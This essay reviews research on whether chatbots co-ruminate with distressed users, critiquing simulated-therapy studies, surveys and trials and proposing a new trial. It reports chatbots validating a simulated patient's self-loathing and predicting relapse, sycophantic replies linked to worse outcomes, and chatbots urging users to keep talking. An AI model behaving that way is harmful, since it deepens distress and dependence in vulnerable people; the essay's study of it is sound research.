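The benefit for the friendship is the most doubtful. Nora may feel close to the assistant, but it won't sit with her at lunch or notice when she is missing from school, so the trade-off could lose much of its benefit. She might also spend less time with Beth. Or she might finish with the subject at night and talk to Beth about something else the next day, which would probably do them both good. She could equally arrive at lunch with the assistant's eleven reasons why Kate might be angry, and Beth would have to go through them too.

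## What has been observed when distressed people talk to chatbots

The study that comes closest to observing co-rumination with a chatbot used patients simulated by a second language model rather than distressed people. Researchers studying real users have mostly measured related things, such as how often people chat, how much they disclose or how much they rely on the chatbot.

### Chatbots as therapists for simulated patients

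Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, tested chatbots as therapists for people with alcohol problems. They wrote 15 patient profiles and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play each patient. Before each reply, Gemini interpreted the therapist's last message based on the patient's beliefs. It then updated ten ratings, such as hopelessness from 1 to 5, and recorded a reason for any change. Finally, it chose a way for the patient to cope, such as venting or changing the topic, and wrote the reply.

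The researchers had the 2025 versions of four chatbots act as therapists: the "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model with almost no instructions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detailed prompt for motivational interviewing. In this method, the therapist draws out people's own reasons for changing. Each chatbot treated 30 simulated patients for up to four weekly sessions, while another 30 patients instead read an official booklet about drinking.

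A separate program checked every patient message for acute psychosis or severe dissociation. Between sessions, a language model wrote an account of the patient's week, including adverse outcomes such as a relapse or a damaged relationship.

| Therapist | Severe decompensation events | Adverse outcomes between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 13 | 268 |
| GPT-5, therapy prompt | 12 | 362 |
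| GPT-5, minimal prompt | 7 | 217 |
| Booklet | 4 | 489 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, therapy prompt | 2 | 262 |

Character.AI had significantly more decompensation events than Gemini or the booklet, but not significantly more than either version of GPT-5. Steenstra and colleagues quickly read the transcripts with such events for themes and concluded that co-rumination was the "primary driver". They blame training that makes models agreeable, though they didn't vary how any model was trained.

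The examples come from Character.AI. A simulated patient compares depression to a flooded mine, and the chatbot suggests ways out, such as moving sideways or feeling along the wall. The patient rejects each suggestion, eventually saying that there is no wall, no fingers and no "me". Later, the chatbot agrees that the patient's mind is a torture machine and praises the metaphor. By the end, a patient calls itself a bad tool that belongs in the trash, and the chatbot agrees with much of this and predicts that the patient will break again. The simulation then records a suicide.

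Only the later exchanges look much like joining in. In the mine conversation, the chatbot does nearly the opposite by offering a way out every time. Beth would be doing the same if she answered each of Nora's fears about Kate with another suggestion and never asked whether they should stop. The mine conversation is repetitive, and each side keeps the other going, but they aren't dwelling on the misery together. This matters to developers because training a chatbot to agree less wouldn't stop it from making one suggestion after another.

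### How far to trust the simulation

The researchers looked for co-rumination only in transcripts where something had gone badly wrong. If it was just as common in the other transcripts, it can't explain why some patients decompensated and others didn't. The researchers also didn't rate co-rumination on a scale, so nobody can check whether more of it was associated with more events.

The counts are also less reliable than they seem. The program checked each message separately, so one patient who stayed in crisis for several messages could produce several events. The thirteen events might therefore come from only a few conversations, in which case the significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

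The booklet is the most awkward comparison. It can't ask a question or agree with anybody, yet it produced four decompensation events, about a third as many as Character.AI. Some of these simulated patients evidently fall apart without any help. Patients who read the booklet also had more than twice as many adverse outcomes as those who talked to GPT-5 with minimal instructions. Taken at face value, the simulation would recommend talking to a chatbot over reading a leaflet. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers had to change the patients' instructions so that they would react to reading.)

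Nine evaluators with experience or knowledge of treating addiction, six of them professionals, rated the simulated patients fairly realistic, at 3.77 out of 5 on average. One picked out a patient's recorded thought that the conversation "feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness", which would describe co-brooding well if a person had written it. Another complained of a "metaphor argument" between two AIs stuck in a loop. The researchers treat that evaluator's remarks about loops partly as a criticism of the simulation and partly as evidence of co-rumination. Two language models can keep extending a metaphor long after a person would have lost patience or left, because each model continues whatever text it receives.

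Steenstra and colleagues reply that the simulated patient's realism matters less than the chatbot's behaviour, because a chatbot that goes along with a simulated delusion could also go along with a real one. That is a fair defence of the findings about the chatbots' replies, but not of those about harm, because a simulated suicide is only a language model's prediction of what a patient would do.

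### How each side can raise the other

Dohnány and colleagues used a simpler simulation to test their idea that chatbots and users strengthen each other's beliefs. They ran 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One copy played a worker whose team hadn't invited them to lunch and who wondered whether this was deliberate. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

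Paranoia in the user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message (a coefficient of .45), and paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the user's next one (.37). Both coefficients control for the paranoia already present on each side, and we can use them to calculate when such a loop would escalate without limit.

Multiplying the coefficients gives about .17, so an extra point of paranoia from the user comes back as only a sixth of a point. If nothing else happened, the effect would soon die out. But some of each side's paranoia also carries over from its own last message. If the same fraction carries over on both sides, the loop grows whenever

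carry-over + √(.45 × .37) > 1

which means whenever the carry-over exceeds about .59. Below that, an alarming remark fades over the next few messages. Above it, the two sides alarm each other more and more until they reach the top of the scale. A chatbot could therefore stop the spiral either by reacting less to the user's last message or by dropping its own earlier guesses.

The simulation can't show which side of that line an ordinary assistant falls on, because Dohnány and colleagues told the chatbot what character to play. The six characters ranged from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions, so the researchers had built in some of the amplification. Paranoia is also narrower than co-rumination, since Nora and Beth could co-ruminate all evening over charitable explanations for Kate's silence. Still, the study measured how each side's messages change what the other writes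 next, which the Character.AI transcripts only illustrate.

### Records of real conversations

Real conversations look much calmer, at least in the one study that counted rumination. For *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) gave 38 university students a wellbeing coach for a week. The coach ran on an unspecified version of OpenAI's GPT. The researchers instructed it to ask open questions, help students set goals and suggest practical strategies. It also kept a record of earlier conversations so it could follow up on a student's concerns.

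Only five students ruminated in their messages, and ruminating messages made up less than 1% of the total. Based on the averages in the paper, there were about nine among roughly 2,150 student messages. One student wrote about an interview that had gone badly and later reported still being unable to stop thinking about it.

That percentage makes rumination look rarer than it was, because most of the messages were about goals and schedules. Students disclosed an emotion in only about 73 messages, so there was about one ruminating message for every eight of these. With only 38 students in the sample, the share of similar students who would ruminate in a week could also plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%.

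The study also excluded the people most likely to ruminate. Shah and colleagues invited only students who scored below 15, the threshold for moderately severe depression, on a standard depression questionnaire, and told them that the coach wasn't for clinical problems. They coded the students' messages but not the coach's, so they measured rumination rather than co-rumination. If the coach had asked a student to go through the interview again, their coding wouldn't have captured it. At best, the results suggest that a chatbot instructed to plan and set goals didn't draw mildly troubled students into going over their problems, which might be because of the instructions, the students or both.

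People who post about chatbots on Reddit describe heavier use. The first part of *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) analysed 230 posts about using AI during mental distress and distinguished several uses that a count of messages would mix together. Some people used the chatbot for a specific task, such as sorting out their thoughts before seeing a therapist. Some wanted to understand one event, and asked whether it had been abuse or whether they were overreacting. Others used the chatbot as an outlet that was always available, and one described spending weeks preoccupied with putting distressing thoughts into AI chats.

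The last case sounds most like co-rumination, but we don't know what the chatbot replied. It is also hard to tell from a post when a question turns into reassurance seeking. "Am I overreacting?" is a sensible thing to ask once, but a conversation in which someone asks it for the tenth night in a row could look the same. We also can't tell from the posts how common each use is, because people choose what to post, and because three researchers who applied the detailed categories separately agreed only moderately (.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

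Complete chat histories could show whether people keep returning to the same problem. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated their chats. The donated sessions averaged about 100 messages. An automated analysis found people seeking emotional or social support in 80% of the sessions and romantic role-play in 68%, so some of the distress may have been part of a story. The researchers classified topics but didn't measure this repetition.

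About 12% of the users said companionship was their main reason for chatting. They reported lower well-being than people who chatted as intensively for other reasons. Among the other users, those readier to disclose personal matters to chatbots had very slightly higher well-being (a slope of .08), but among companionship users they had lower well-being (.08 − .38 = −.30). This difference in slopes wasn't significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, so it may depend on how companionship is measured.

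### Which came first

Zhang and colleagues point out that people with low well-being may be more likely to turn to a chatbot for company and to confide in it. This would be reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is the cause. Surveys of friends have the same problem.

An invented example shows how large a difference this can produce. Suppose that 20% of adults are depressed, and that 20% of depressed adults talk to a chatbot every night, compared with 10% of other adults. Out of 1,000 adults, 40 depressed people and 80 others would then chat nightly. A third of the nightly users would be depressed, compared with 18% of everyone else, even if chatting did not affect anyone's mood.

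A 2026 survey of 20,847 American adults in *JAMA Network Open* found more depressive symptoms among people who used generative AI every day. With a sample this large, the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether daily use leads to depressive symptoms or the reverse. The questions also covered generative AI use in general, which includes tasks such as writing spreadsheet formulas that don't involve co-rumination.

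In the second part of their study, Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support about what the chatbots did. All had recently had mental health problems, and about half had thought about suicide or wished they were dead in the past year. The survey didn't distinguish between chatbots.

The researchers asked participants how often a chatbot had encouraged them to keep talking to it. Those who reported more encouragement relied more on AI (a correlation of .24) and more often used it in place of human support (.19). The researchers controlled for distress and for how often people used AI, which removes the simplest form of reverse causation but not all of it. Someone who depends on a chatbot may be more likely to remember "I'm here whenever you need me" as an invitation than as politeness. The chatbot may also be more likely to write it to someone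 who says they have nobody else.

Some of the other questions come closer to measuring co-rumination than the ones about reliance do. People whose chatbots helped them organize their thoughts reported more good outcomes from the conversations (.35) and fewer bad ones (−.33). Sycophantic replies (.39) and generic or repetitive replies (.37) were associated with more bad outcomes. This looks a little like the difference between co-reflection and co-brooding. However, people judged the chatbot's behaviour and its effects in the same questionnaire, looking back over a year, so someone who came away feeling worse may well have decided afterwards that the replies were repetitive.

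The most common reason for choosing a chatbot, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. About half the people in the survey often used AI as an outlet for ongoing concerns. Nora might not phone Beth a third time in one evening if Beth has an exam the next morning, but she has no such reason to hold back with a chatbot. People may therefore take their most repetitive conversations to chatbots out of consideration for their friends, which would spare the friends but also remove one of Nora's reasons to stop.

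People were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted when a chatbot had suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer (odds ratio 2.0). This may be because people who have friends to contact are more likely to receive and remember the suggestion. Suggesting professional help had no detectable association with seeking it.

The largest gap in this evidence is teenagers, because the surveys and usage records above cover only adults and university students. Steenstra and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.4 million young Americans used general-purpose language models for their mental health needs as of 2025. The estimate comes from a survey of people aged 12 to 21, so not all were teenagers, and it counted anyone who had asked for advice, however briefly. Most research on co-rumination is about adolescents, while most research on distressed people and chatbots is about adults,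 so applying one to the other means comparing different age groups as well as different listeners.

### What people do when researchers assign the conversation

Dohnány and colleagues cite two 2025 studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mainly because of a subset of very isolated participants. One of the studies was a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o. The trial doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because randomization addresses reverse causation only for what the researchers randomize, and they did not randomize how much people used the chatbot.

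The researchers randomized whether people used text or voice, and whether their conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended, but people chose how long to chat. A link between longer chats and loneliness could therefore arise because lonelier people chatted for longer. The randomized comparison between kinds of conversation is more relevant here. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than people assigned open-ended ones, but tended to depend less on the chatbot. Personal conversations aren't necessarily co-rumination, though, since they can be about things other than problems, such as what someone is grateful for.

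In a smaller experiment, *AI as Your Ally* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 150 people vent once to a chatbot and once in a journal, a week apart. They felt less angry, frustrated and afraid after venting to the chatbot than after journaling, but no better supported and no less lonely.

In the experiment by Tudder and colleagues, by contrast, instructions to co-ruminate left friends more upset. Those friends had to go over the problem several times and explore the feelings in depth, and they were compared with friends having an ordinary conversation, not with people writing in a journal. Venting once to a chatbot may be too brief to make people feel worse. The relief also fits what Rimé would expect from sympathy, but he would predict that it fades, which an experiment that measures mood straight after one session can't test.

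The breakup trial from May 2026 found less distress a week after a single reframing session. But its comparison group didn't talk to a chatbot, and the venting trial ended too early to observe recovery, so the two trials together don't show that reframing helps people recover while venting only brings relief.

### What the studies measured instead

| Study | Who took part | Closest measure to co-rumination |
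|---|---|---|
| Steenstra and colleagues | Simulated patients | A quick reading of transcripts that contained crises |
| Dohnány and colleagues | Simulated users | Paranoia in each message, on both sides |
| Shah and colleagues | 38 students | Rumination in the students' messages |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 Character.AI users | How readily people disclose to chatbots |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | 202 adults with mental health problems | Remembered encouragement to keep talking |
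| *JAMA Network Open* survey | 20,847 adults | How often people use generative AI |
| OpenAI and MIT trial | 981 adults | Time spent chatting, and type of topic |
| Venting trial | 150 people | One session of venting |

Only Steenstra and colleagues looked for co-rumination itself, and they used simulated patients. Shah and colleagues came closest with real users, but coded only the students' side of the conversation. The other measures could all be high without co-rumination. For example, Nora could use a chatbot daily for homework, tell it a secret in one sentence, or vent to it once and then go to bed.

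Co-rumination with chatbots wouldn't be very hard to measure directly, because chat logs contain both sides of every conversation. No one has such a complete record of a school friendship. Researchers could have observers rate whole conversations for the five characteristics in Rose's definition and count how often someone returns to the same problem with no new facts. They could then compare each person's mood after evenings with more and less co-rumination. If mood was lower after evenings with more, a bad day could still have caused both the low mood and the co-rumination.

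### A trial that would fill the gap

To separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of a bad day, researchers would have to change how the chatbot answers. They could recruit people with a current problem that they can't quickly settle, such as a breakup or a friend who has stopped replying, and randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group would use an ordinary assistant. Another would use the same model with an instruction to notice when the person raises the same problem again and nothing has changed, acknowledge the feeling, and then help the person step back or decide what to do. The third would cope as they usually do, without an assistant.

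Using a chatbot designed to co-ruminate would give a study a larger contrast between conditions, but giving one to distressed people for weeks would be hard to justify. Trying to reduce whatever co-rumination already happens avoids that problem and would also help a developer decide whether to change the product.

The trial would need to last at least several weeks and let people return whenever they liked, because a habit wouldn't show in one session. Observers who don't know which group each transcript came from would rate the transcripts to check that the instruction reduced co-rumination. If the ordinary assistant hardly co-ruminated anyway, the trial would find little difference. The researchers would measure distress and solitary rumination on days when people hadn't just been chatting, and again a few months later. They should also ask how much time people spend with friends, since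 Nora could feel better because the assistant encouraged her to go back to Beth.

They would have to compare everyone in each group, including people who stopped using the assistant. Comparing heavy users with light ones would bring reverse causation straight back. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in distress between two groups, they would need about

2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392

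people in each, or nearly 1,200 altogether. That is only a little larger than the OpenAI and MIT trial.

If the instruction halved the number of times people went back over the same problem but their distress didn't change, going over problems with a chatbot would look more like a symptom of distress than a cause. If distress also fell, co-rumination would be a likely cause, but the help with stepping back might have reduced distress by itself. The researchers could test this by adding a group whose assistant just changes the subject.
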